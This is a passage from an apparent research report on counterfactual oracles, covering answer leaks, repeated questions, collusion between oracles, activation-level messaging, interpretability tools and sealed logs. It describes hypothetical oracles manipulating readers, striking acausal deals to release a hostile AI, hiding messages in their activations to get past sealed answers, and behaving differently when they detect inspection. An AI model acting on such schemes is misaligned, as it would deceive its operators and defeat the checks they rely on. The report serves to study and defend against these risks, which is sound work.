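All this assumes an oracle that compares expected scores, as a planner would. A network that only learns to match recorded results isn't rewarded for choosing between outcomes, so a leak mostly affects it as the company formula describes. A network that learns by trial and error falls between the two. Its training doesn't push it towards escape messages if nothing leaks, but if there is a leak, an answer that happens to be slightly persuasive could get a higher score, and training would then reinforce it.

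The formula also understates the risk by treating q as fixed. A message addressed to the night-shift technician is more likely to leak than a dull forecast. For a manipulative answer, q should be the probability that this particular answer leaks, which the oracle can raise through its choice of words.

### Asking again

The most ordinary leak comes from operators repeating their questions. When the draw erases an answer, an operator who still needs it asks again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, but Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do it anyway, perhaps after rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts.

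Suppose the draw erases one answer in a hundred and the operators ask once more after each erasure. After an erasure, people then read the second answer 99% of the time. The oracle would have given the same forecast both times, so asking again has the same effect as a leak with q = 0.99. Under the company formula, the forecast for a company with a base profit of 6 settles at 10.39, close to where it would settle if every answer were published.

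In the online discussion *Oracle paper*, a commenter suggested solving this with an oracle that assumes people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. Armstrong replied that it would then be forecasting a world in which somebody asks the question n times and loses the answer every time. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. Armstrong expected "very frustrated behaviours" from the person asking, and the oracle would base all its answers on that strange world. Armstrong preferred to discourage repeated questions.

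A more robust rule is to make one draw for each outcome instead of one for each question. If the draw erases the forecast of a company's profit for 2027, every answer about that profit stays sealed until the system has recorded the actual figure, no matter how or when someone asks. The rule has to cover earlier questions as well. If people read a forecast of the profit on Monday and the draw erases another on Tuesday, investors have already reacted to the first by the time the second episode begins.

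The rule gets harder to apply when questions are only loosely related. Investors can infer a good deal about a company's profit from a forecast of its revenue, or from a forecast for its main supplier. Rubi and Johannes point out that any logical connection between the answers to different questions can leak information about a hidden answer. Operators will have to decide which questions to group together, and they should make the groups broader where readers react strongly.

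Repeating a forecast can be harmless. Suppose a student will pass an exam unless somebody predicts that she will fail. An honest oracle makes one hidden forecast, then a second that she hears. It predicts a pass both times, because that answer remains true when she hears it, and she passes. Repetition causes trouble when hearing the honest answer changes the result, as it does for the companies.

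### Several predictors of one outcome

In Rubi and Johannes's version of the earlier two-oracle problem, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. The oracles correct for each other's forecasts until they reach a self-fulfilling one. Removing one oracle from such a group changes very little, so hiding one answer at a time barely helps.

In the company example, separate draws sometimes erase both answers at once, so the forecasts stay below 10.5. If each draw erases a fraction e of the answers, the effect is the same as a leak with q = 1 − e. Rare erasures make a single oracle more useful, but they make a pair worse. Both oracles settle at 10.39 instead of 6 when one answer in a hundred is erased, and at 7.29 when half are.

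In these examples a forecast pulls the outcome towards itself, but a forecast can also push the outcome away, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study a model where several predictors influence the outcome in this second way, and each gradually adjusts to the errors it observes. They prove that the forecasts converge if the predictors learn slowly enough relative to their total influence on the outcome. They also prove that for any fixed learning speed, a large enough total influence can make the forecasts chaotic, so that tiny differences in the initial forecasts lead to quite different later ones.

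A simpler calculation shows how adding oracles can cause this. Suppose each published forecast lowers the outcome by 0.3 times its own value, and each oracle retrains fully on the episodes in which only its own answer stayed hidden. With four oracles, each learns from three others whose combined influence is 0.9, and the swings die out. With five, the combined influence is 1.2, and each swing is larger than the last. The swings grow even though nobody has inspected a hidden answer and no single forecast has much effect.

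A shared draw would prevent this. The companies could base it on a public random number released after all the answers are fixed. But they would also have to agree on which questions concern the same outcome and trust each other to keep the answers sealed. Competitors may find that difficult, especially if one of them makes money from its forecasts.

### Deals between oracles

So far the oracles have influenced each other only through published forecasts and training. Stuart Armstrong has described a worse possibility, in which two capable oracles cooperate against their operators without communicating.

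Call the two oracles A and B, each with its own draw to decide whether its answer is erased. Each can give an honest answer or a manipulative one that would lead its readers to build a hostile AI. Suppose people read B's manipulative answer while A's answer is erased. The AI they build then arranges the world so that A's manipulative answer gets the top score. If people instead read A's manipulative answer while B's is erased, the AI they build does the same for B. Each oracle thus does damage in an episode where its own reward is fixed at 0, and is rewarded in an episode where the other did the damage.

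Made-up scores show why this is attractive. Suppose each draw erases an answer with probability e = 0.01, and an honest answer scores 0.7 when both oracles are honest. If both are manipulative, then in an episode where the system scores A, people read B's answer 99% of the time and A gets 1. The other 1% of the time, both answers are hidden and A gets 0.1. A's average is 0.991, well above 0.7. In Armstrong's version, what an oracle gains when people read the other's message only has to exceed e / (1 − e) times what it loses when both answers are hidden. Here that factor is 1/99, so even a small gain would be enough.

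Whether the oracles would make the deal depends on how they reason. A causal reasoner considers only what its own answer causes. If B is honest, A gains nothing from a manipulative answer, so two causal reasoners who start out honest stay honest. Other reasoners treat their own choice as also determining what similar reasoners choose. Two such oracles could each conclude that either both will manipulate or neither will, and prefer that both do. Researchers call such a bargain "acausal" because neither side causes the other to keep it.

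Making one's own oracle a causal reasoner isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong shows that if oracle B commits itself to the manipulative answer and oracle A can work this out, perhaps by reading B's code, a purely causal A does best by joining in.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* pointed out that even a single oracle might reason this way about the past. If it chooses an answer designed to free an AI, its choice is evidence that similar oracles made the same choice earlier, and so that one of them is already free and about to release it. The answer doesn't cause the earlier escape, but an oracle that treats its choices as evidence might still count that escape as a benefit of the answer. Rubi and Johannes add that ordinary training can't screen out such reasoners, because a clever acausal reasoner behaves exactly like a causal one when no deal is available.

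No one has observed oracles making a deal like this, but researchers have measured the underlying reasoning in language models. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

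Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and had usually switched completely by between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of its decisions, and went back to defecting above that. The models' reasoning texts mostly justified cooperation as the best choice for the model itself, on the grounds that a similar player would decide the same way.

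The models played a simple game whose prompt raised the subject of similarity, and Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder to get with more than two players. This is very different from two oracles planning the release of a hostile AI. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a trained model will reason causally by default, and two copies of one oracle would be about as similar as two players can be.

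To fix this, Armstrong proposes an oracle that reasons in two steps. It first works out what everyone else would do if it and every copy of it gave some harmless default answer. It then holds those responses fixed and chooses its own best answer by causal reasoning. In the example, B has no reason to manipulate if A gives the default answer, so B is honest, and A then does best by being honest too. According to Armstrong, a group of counterfactual oracles is safe if all but one reason this way, or if every member uses either this method or plain causal reasoning.

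The fix has several weaknesses, and Armstrong lists most of them:

- If B would manipulate whatever A does, A's second step leads it to join in. B therefore gains by pretending to be committed, and A has to see through the bluff.
- A holds a false picture of the world, since it assumes that others are responding to an answer it may not give. Its forecasts can suffer for that.
- An oracle that reasons this way would want any successor it designed to reason differently, so the method may not survive further training or self-modification.
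- The oracle has to know which oracle it is. Ofer, the commenter quoted earlier on myopia, objected that a trained model can't rule out being a simulation run by some distant AI, and that saying otherwise in the question doesn't help, because the simulated question could say the same.

Rubi and Johannes write that they don't know how to make training more likely to produce an oracle that ignores both its causal and its acausal influence.

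A shared draw looks more promising, at least against the two-oracle deal. That deal relies on episodes in which the system scores one oracle's answer while people read the other's. If a single draw decides whether both answers are hidden or neither is, those episodes never occur, and neither oracle can reward the other. This works however the oracles reason, but only for oracles that share the draw.

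Oracles could make a similar deal across time, and a shared draw between today's oracles wouldn't prevent it. Suppose an oracle forecasts two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take control tomorrow whatever happens. That AI could reward the oracle in an erased episode for having written an answer that, had people read it, would have led them to build the AI sooner. An earlier oracle whose forecast period overlaps could make the same deal with the AI built sooner, and so on backwards. Armstrong suggests keeping forecast periods to a few minutes, or agreeing on a date that no oracle's forecast period covers, which would break the chain. This scenario requires a hostile AI that is coming anyway and that rewards oracles for past help, so it is a weaker reason for concern than a repeated question. Short forecast periods are still sensible, because they also leave less time for ordinary leaks.

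### Planting random answers

The causal-path test finds only the paths that somebody thinks of. To look for others, the operators can replace some hidden answers with random ones and check whether the outcome varies with them. If nothing leaks, the outcome, such as a company's profit, is unrelated to the random answers.

The numbers have to be random because the oracle's forecasts, if accurate, would match the profits even without a leak. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this problem in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a fixed rule computes each prediction from the known facts of the case, the data can't, without further assumptions, separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the facts. Adding randomness to the predictions makes it possible to separate them.

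This experiment is awkward in ordinary use because it means giving people false predictions. A bank, for example, would have to set interest rates at random. Planting answers in erased episodes avoids this problem, since nobody is supposed to see those answers.

The operators draw a random number for each test episode and send it through the same storage, logs and monitors as a real answer. Once the profits are known, they fit a straight line relating the profits to the planted numbers. In the company example, the slope should be 0.6q, because a leaked forecast moves the profit by 0.6 times its value and a fraction q of forecasts leak. A slope clearly different from zero reveals a leak.

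The number of episodes needed follows from standard statistics. Suppose the planted numbers vary as much as the profits do for other reasons. The uncertainty in the slope is then about 1/√n after n episodes. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real leak, the slope has to be about 2.8 times that uncertainty. This gives n = (2.8 / 0.6q)², or more precisely:

| Leak probability q | Planted episodes needed |
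|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 2,180 |
| 0.01 | 218,000 |

(The figures in this paragraph were calculated for this report.) If one episode in a hundred is erased, getting 2,180 episodes with planted answers would take 218,000 questions, even if the operators planted an answer in every erased episode. Tripling the spread of the planted numbers would cut the episodes needed to a ninth, about 240. But implausible forecasts may set off alarms that plausible ones wouldn't, and the test would then measure how implausible forecasts leak.

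Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, develop a similar test for yes-or-no outcomes. It assigns "yes" and "no" predictions at random and compares how often the event happens in the two groups. If a randomly assigned "yes" raises the chance of the event from 50% to 53%, their formula requires about 2,130 cases in each group. With that many cases, however, the average result only just reaches significance, so a real test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases.

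Their trial on real data shows that such tests can easily miss a small effect. They used records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full men's data, position had a statistically significant but tiny effect. In random samples of 100,000, the test found it only 52% of the time. Clicks were very rare, which made the effect harder to detect. An oracle's operators would face the same difficulty with questions about rare disasters.

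A clean result must therefore be reported with the largest leak it can't rule out. If 2,180 planted episodes give a slope of exactly zero, the data are still consistent with leaks of up to about 7%. That would be reassuring if manipulation benefited the oracle only when leaks exceeded 67%, and fairly reassuring if the threshold were 14%. It provides almost no reassurance if a message reduces the oracle's reward so little that one leak in 300 makes it worthwhile. Detecting a leak that rare would take about two million planted episodes.

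The slope also combines how often answers leak with how strongly people react to them, and the test can't separate the two. It also can't detect effects that cancel out. If leaked forecasts raise some companies' profits and lower others', the average slope may be zero. For this reason, Gower-Winter and Krempl warn that their test can show that predictions influence outcomes but can't rule it out.

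Some paths bypass the planted answer. If an operator asks again after an erasure, people read the oracle's real forecast, which doesn't depend on the planted number. A rival oracle's forecasts don't depend on it either. And if a researcher has been reading the oracle's activations, those activations contain its real forecast, whatever number the operators put in the file.

The most serious gap is that random outputs can't show the effect of an answer written to persuade. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that randomised predictions reveal the effects only of predictions that the random process could have produced, a condition they call "output overlap". A technician has no reason to copy, mention or act on a random profit figure, but a message from a capable oracle might supply a very good one. The operators can plant persuasive messages written by people or by other AIs, which would at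 least show how their staff and monitors respond to an attempt. But they can't plant a message more persuasive than anything they know how to write, so against a very capable oracle they have to block the route from inspection to outcome.

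## Reading the AI's internal states

A tool that reads a network's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs, can reveal information that depends on the answer even when the answer stays sealed, because the network computes its answer from them. Under the causal-path test, a researcher who studies the activations during an erased episode therefore counts as another reader. Inspecting only the activations might still narrow the route from inspection to outcome, since a person can't interpret them without a tool and the scorer never looks at them.

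The natural-language autoencoder that revealed a planned rhyme can also reveal a number the model hasn't written yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and a separate method supported this.

### From one number to a page of text

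A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to produce a single score. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns from many activations, then rebuilds each new activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its output is a list of those patterns and their weights. The patterns have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

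An activation oracle is a copy of the language model that takes activations as an extra input and answers a researcher's questions about them in words. It is a reading tool, not an oracle in the sense used so far. Anthropic describes training it on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment, and on predicting the text just before or after the word that the activation came from.

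A natural-language autoencoder describes each activation in up to about 500 tokens, without needing a question. Its second copy rebuilds the activations from these descriptions, capturing 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The table gives a rough upper limit on how much each tool can pass on from one activation, in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. (The limits are illustrations added here. They assume 100,000 possible tokens or dictionary patterns, and ordinary English carries much less than the maximum.)

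| Tool | What a person gets | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with an alarm | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Probe with a score out of 100 | One number | 7 bits |
| Sparse autoencoder | 25 active patterns | 330 bits |
| Activation oracle | An answer of 30 tokens | 500 bits |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A description of 500 tokens | 8,300 bits |

A low limit on how much a tool returns isn't enough to make it safe, because a forecast is also short. Choosing one profit figure out of a thousand takes only 10 bits. A probe trained to estimate profits could give the oracle's forecast to within about 1% of the range, while a probe for deception with the same capacity should reveal much less about the profit. Operators therefore have to consider what a probe measures as well as how much it returns. How much it returns matters more for a second danger, in which the oracle uses its activations to send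 somebody a message.

### A second output

Suppose a capable oracle expects a researcher to run a natural-language autoencoder on its activations in every episode. While writing an honest forecast of 6 to be sealed, it could hold an idea in its activations that gives the researcher a reason to tamper with the recorded profit. The activations would then be a second, unsealed output.

A message in the AI's internal states would also reduce the accuracy of its forecast less than a message in the answer would. If the forecast doesn't change at all, any chance of a leak, however small, is enough for the AI to benefit from manipulation.

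The scheme requires an oracle that can shape its own activations without changing its answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether language models can do this by telling Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measuring how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word. In every model, the match was stronger than when the model was told not to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction, but prompts that only mentioned the word had a much weaker effect or none.

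A network computes in layers, each passing its activations to the next. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern for "aquariums" faded by the last layer, so it had effectively no influence on the sentence the model wrote.

Models can also carry out a calculation this way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. They used a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the list went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In the last layers, it switched to the rest of the word. Larger models tended to succeed at such tasks more often.

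In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran a similar copying test on 25 open-weight models, with 50 sentences and 10 concepts such as bread. They compared the rise in a concept's signal with its ordinary variation between sentences. When told to think about a concept, Llama 3.1 8B raised the signal by about 14 times that variation, and GPT-OSS 20B by only 0.8 times. Most models could also adjust a concept's strength in roughly the right order on a scale of one to four, but none could confine the concept to a chosen layer.

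They had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. Its accuracy didn't measurably change at any of five difficulty levels, although the concept's signal weakened on harder problems. In the copying test, a natural-language autoencoder named the concept in 32% of the trials where Gemma was thinking about it. A one-word message would therefore have reached a reader about a third of the time, with no visible effect on the model's main task.

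These experiments name the concept in the prompt, which makes the task easier for the model. An oracle might instead have to learn from the consequences how to influence a reading. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to this by showing models sentences labelled according to the models' own activations, then asking them to produce activations matching a given label. The models sometimes succeeded even when the researchers chose the sentence, but the effect was much smaller than when the models wrote freely.

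Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) explain much of that difference in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. At every turn, they showed a model a score computed from its activations and told it to raise or lower that score. They compared each session with one that displayed random scores. When writing freely, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points in 20 turns. But its sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts when those models processed them, so it may simply have learned which sentences score well.

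When the sentence was fixed, seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. Qwen3.5-27B did best, with a 1.8-point gap between its scores when trying to raise them and when trying to lower them, on a scale where ordinary sentences differ by up to about 100 points. In a further experiment with six safety monitors, no model lowered its scores as instructed.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile in detail. Qwen3.6-27B came 23rd out of 25 in Kowalski and colleagues' ranking, yet it was one of only three models that showed any control with a fixed sentence in Baldelli and colleagues' test. Overall, though, today's models can put a nameable idea into their activations when a prompt asks for it, but they can barely move an arbitrary score by trial and error. This makes tools that return words more worrying than tools that return scores. However, the largest model Baldelli and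 colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, so their result provides limited reassurance about a much more capable oracle.

### Why an oracle might never send a message

An oracle also needs an incentive to send messages, and training supplies one only if readings affect the reward. If every reading is kept from anyone who could influence the profit or the scorer, a message earns nothing, so training on the sealed forecasts does not favour a network that sends messages. The ability to send them can still grow by accident. Kowalski and colleagues scored two Olmo models, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, on a scale from 0 to 1 for overall control. The scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training aimed at this.

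This argument is convincing for a network that only learns to match recorded results. It is weaker for an oracle that plans, which could respond to an incentive it has only read about. The Claude models responded to a promised reward without practice, given only a sentence in the prompt. An oracle that has read about its operators' inspection procedures might not need practice either. If a reading of the oracle's internal states reaches someone who can affect the outcome, the argument fails for both kinds of oracle.

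A fixed probe is useful as a second line of defence because even if its reading reaches the wrong person, one number leaves little room for persuasion. To keep the reading to one number, the operators should choose the probe before the episode and take one score for the whole answer, since scoring each of 500 tokens would produce 500 numbers. The more probes they add, the more the reading resembles the output of a sparse autoencoder. If an alarm leads an engineer to run a natural-language autoencoder on the same activations, the oracle can use the alarm's one bit to get a page of text read.

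### How reliable the text is

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported that it matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that the released tools often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when researchers pressed them to be specific. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

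Many apparent successes came from text inversion, a term from the ICML paper. Activation oracles are trained mostly to predict the words near an activation, so they can often answer a question by recovering the nearby text and paraphrasing it. The researcher then learns nothing that isn't already in the transcript, even though the answer looks like insight into the model's thinking.

The researchers therefore devised three tasks where recovering the text couldn't help, and the tools performed at or near chance on all of them. In one, the tool had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. In another, the model's reasoning text didn't mention the user, and the tool couldn't reliably tell whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. In the third, a logic puzzle was missing a piece of information,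 and the tool couldn't identify what was confusing the model. The tools did better when given a multiple-choice list of plausible explanations.

Given the arithmetic failure, a released activation oracle would probably be bad at leaking a profit forecast. Relying on this would be risky, since the natural-language autoencoder did recover 491. Developers are also trying to improve activation oracles, so far with modest results. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that four changes to the training made the tools considerably easier to use but only marginally more capable.

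Training an inspection tool on the model it will inspect can make the tool worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a small model to play a guessing game, giving clues to a secret word without saying it. They then trained inspection tools called activation oracles on those copies. When inspecting the copies that gave the most clues, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a copy with a different secret word, and 35% for one trained on a copy with the same word.

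A simple probe could still find the word inside the activation oracle that failed to name it, so the fault lay in how the tool turned its internal state into an answer. The differences were smaller for players that refused to give clues, and these results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model with artificial secrets. Still, they suggest training the inspection tool on an earlier version of the oracle, from before it could have learned to hide anything.

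The effect may not extend to natural-language autoencoders. In the earlier audit of a model with a hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the autoencoder from that same model, and the autoencoder's output sometimes included an explicit mention of the motive.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of whether the tools explain behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case a model made a coding error, and renaming some misleading parameters in the prompt was expected to prevent it. Another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could always read the transcript, and in some trials it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.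 None of the tools improved its predictions.

The tools' output nearly always included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues note that their cases were simpler than those in Anthropic's safety reports, and that the tools may still be good at detecting what a model believes. They would treat causal claims based on the tools only as suggestive evidence.

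An oracle's operators mostly need to answer causal questions. Wei Dai's two oracles, one aiming to match the true result and the other aiming for a high score, differ only in what they would do if tampering were possible. If a tool reported "thinking about the score", the operators still wouldn't know which of the two they had. The best evidence for the tools remains the earlier audit, in which a natural-language autoencoder helped, but auditors without the training data still usually failed.

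Probes and other tools with restricted output leave less room for a message than free text does. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites the suggestion that activation oracles may also give more signal through multiple-choice answers, yes-or-no answers or numerical scores than through free text, which strengthens the case for restricted-output tools.

### Microscope AI

A more radical idea is to stop asking the AI for answers. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, suggested using a trained network as a microscope, and Evan Hubinger helped popularise the proposal as "microscope AI". Developers train a network to predict something, then study its insides to find out what it has learned, and people use that knowledge to make their own decisions. In the company example, researchers might discover that the network relies heavily on late deliveries from suppliers. Analysts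 would then track deliveries and forecast the profit themselves.

This avoids the incentive problem if training uses only past profits and ends before anyone looks inside the network, because nothing a reader does can then change a reward. The protection disappears if the developers later retrain the network on new profits, which the analysts' decisions will have affected, just as leaked forecasts affect profits in the company formula.

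But people still have to trust what the microscope shows them. If the tool is a natural-language autoencoder, a trained language model is again writing text that people act on. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second copy of the model can rebuild the activation, regardless of how people respond to them. That incentive is much safer than an ordinary oracle's, but it creates a risk that the two copies will develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so the reconstruction relied mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. They think enough further training would probably produce a code. Their test also can't detect a message that the inspected network has put into its activations, since such a message could be in plain English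 and would survive translation.

Microscope AI would make it harder for a hostile network to pass researchers a message, because the network wouldn't know which part of itself they would examine and wouldn't have been rewarded for preparing one. The larger obstacle at present is that the method barely works. The closest example in Gurnee and colleagues' work is their tool showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a protein's biological function from its raw sequence, which a researcher could have found out by asking the model. Forecasting a profit would require knowing which factors cause which results and how strongly, and CHIVE suggests that current tools seldom reveal even the causes of a model's own behaviour.

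### Weights, copies and live runs

A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same while it answers a question. They contain no particular answer, but anyone who has the weights and a pending question can produce the hidden answer by running the network, so inspecting them is less safe than it looks. If the operators seal a forecast of a company's profit in January and the company publishes the figure in December, anyone with the weights and the question could reproduce the forecast before then. Inspectors who work on the weights during that time should have no access to the pending questions and no way to affect the profit.

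Most of the tools described here need activations, so inspecting the weights usually means running a copy of the network on some input. The best inputs are old questions whose results are already on record. Inspectors can use the activations to study how the copy processes those questions, and nothing they do can change the recorded results. Questions about a supplier or competitor of a company with a pending forecast are a poor choice, because inspectors might also learn what the copy predicts for that company.

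Inspecting a copy can reveal lasting habits even on unrelated questions. Bersia and Gaintseva gave their players requests that had nothing to do with the game, and probes could still identify almost perfectly the secret word each player had learned. They caution that the probes may have recognised the individual model rather than the word. Another of their tests, for the word itself, did little better than chance on these requests in some settings. It is therefore reasonable to inspect a copy for a general tendency to manipulate, but this may miss a tendency that appears only on certain questions.

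The copy may also behave differently because it recognises the inspection. Natural-language autoencoders pick up signs that a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations they examined, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned suspicion in its text. Using real past questions in the usual format should reduce this problem, though an oracle with up-to-date knowledge might notice that the results are already public.

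Only the activations from the live run show what produced a particular hidden answer. They are also the most likely to contain that answer, so running a text-producing tool on them before the reward is final should count as reading it. Operators have another reason to wait if the tool is a natural-language autoencoder, because using it to read every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. They could store the activations, or recreate them by replaying the run exactly, and examine them after scoring. If a danger can't wait, the safest live check is a single probe, chosen in advance, that measures something unrelated to the forecast, with the result kept from anyone who could affect the outcome.

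## Keeping, sealing and deleting logs

Waiting until the reward is final helps only if operators may eventually open the records of an erased episode, and descriptions of the scheme differ on whether they may. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, people never see an erased answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the same proposal as hiding the answer until the question resolves. A permanent ban would prevent operators from auditing the only episodes that train the oracle.

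For a myopic oracle, as the earlier algebra showed, hiding the answer until the question resolves is enough, provided the reward is then final. Companies sometimes restate their accounts, and an auditor may find a fault in the scorer. If the operators recalculate old rewards after reading the logs, the readers can influence the reward. The operators should fix the scorer for future episodes and keep the old scores.

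### What "never" adds

Rubi and Johannes think myopia could plausibly be the default result of training, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. They describe two non-myopic oracles that would fit the training data equally well. One maximises its total accuracy over every question it will answer, which gives it an incentive to seek a rapid stream of easy questions. The other minimises its total error, so it has an incentive to stop people asking questions. Either could use an opened log to influence the people who choose the next questions.

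Never opening the erased logs closes that route, but other routes may stay open. The oracle has no information about which answers the draw will erase, so it writes the same kind of text every time, and people read all the answers that aren't erased. To illustrate, suppose each reading of a manipulative text gains the oracle G in later rewards, and the operators erase a fraction e of the answers. The average gain per question is (1 − e)G if they never open the erased answers, and G if they open them after scoring. Opening the logs therefore raises the gain by about 1% when one answer in a hundred is erased, and doubles it when half are. In an initial training period when every answer is hidden, the oracle can reach people only through opened logs.

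Ensuring that a log is never read is therefore most valuable early in training and adds fairly little once most answers are public. It remains valuable if the log contains much more than the published answer, such as twenty pages of reasoning behind a single number.

The other reason for "never" is that an opened log can affect a question still pending. The log of a 2027 forecast might discuss a supplier whose 2028 profit another erased forecast predicts. If an analyst reads the first log and trades on it, the second forecast is scored in a world that has already reacted to the oracle's views. Over many rounds this could push the forecasts towards self-fulfilling values, as in the earlier example of two oracles with separate draws. Rubi and Johannes also describe an oracle that cares how accurate its forecasts look in hindsight. Such an oracle would use any later chance to make its earlier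 forecasts come true, and a log opened too soon might give it that chance.

The operators can avoid most of this by extending the rule of one draw per outcome, so that a log stays sealed until the system has scored every related question. That works for isolated questions, but if the operators ask for a new one-year forecast every quarter, some related forecast is always pending, and the logs are never unsealed unless the operators leave gaps in the schedule.

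### The order of the steps

A procedure that allows later reading could go as follows:

1. The oracle finishes its answer, and the system fixes it. The answer, the reasoning text and any saved activations go into encrypted storage as the oracle produces them, since nobody knows yet whether the draw will erase the episode.
2. A random source that the oracle can't reach makes the draw.
3. In a read episode, the operators shut the oracle down and unlock the log. In an erased episode, the log stays sealed and only the scorer receives the answer.
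4. When the outcome is known, the system records it and computes the reward.
5. The system makes any training update, and the episode ends.
6. Once no related question is pending, the operators open the log or destroy it.

A sealed log can still leak information. The size of the encrypted file, the time the run took and the computing bill may all depend on the hidden answer. If the oracle writes three pages when it expects a company to fail and one line otherwise, the file size reveals the forecast. Padding every log to the same size and ending every run at a fixed time would prevent this. The operators should also check their error handling, because a program that emails the last few lines of a crashed run to an engineer exposes part of the log.

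At the last step they needn't treat every log the same way. Suppose 5% of 500 erased logs contain an attempt to tamper with the scorer. Opening 50 logs at random gives a 93% chance of finding at least one, provided the inspectors recognise it, and the operators can destroy the other 450 unread. (This is a standard probability calculation, made here.)

### Commitments and split keys

Outsiders may want evidence that the operators followed the procedure. Companies that share a draw, for instance, must trust each other not to open logs early or rewrite them later. Standard cryptography helps with both problems, though not equally well.

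A cryptographic commitment guards against someone rewriting the log. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of digits called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The operators publish the hash when they seal the log. After scoring, they release the log, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

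The published hash is computed from the hidden answer, so it can reveal that answer while the outcome is still undecided. If the sealed file contains only a forecast, and there are a thousand possible forecasts, an investor can hash all thousand and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and to seal that number with the log.

The random number can also keep an oracle from hiding a message in the hash. A very capable oracle that could predict the number might try different wordings until the hash spelled out part of a message. Controlling ten bits of the hash would take about a thousand tries. Drawing the number after the answer is fixed makes this impossible.

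A commitment doesn't show that nobody has read the log. For that, the operators can encrypt the log and split the key among several people, so that no one person can open it. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. The system picks a random slope, say 4, and takes the line y = 7 + 4x. The keyholders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7 at x = 0. One keyholder alone has a single point, and lines through that point lead to every possible key. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point rules out nothing.)

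The keyholders should be people who can't affect the outcome and don't profit from it. Splitting the key among them makes it harder to open the log early, but it doesn't prove that nobody did, because two keyholders could meet in secret and decrypt the log without leaving a trace. The text also existed unencrypted on the machine that ran the oracle, where someone could have read it.

Splitting the decryption key into shares also makes the log easier to destroy. If rebuilding the key takes three of five shares, destroying any three leaves too few. Every backup of the encrypted log then becomes unreadable, including backups the operators have forgotten about.

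### Replaying a run instead of storing it

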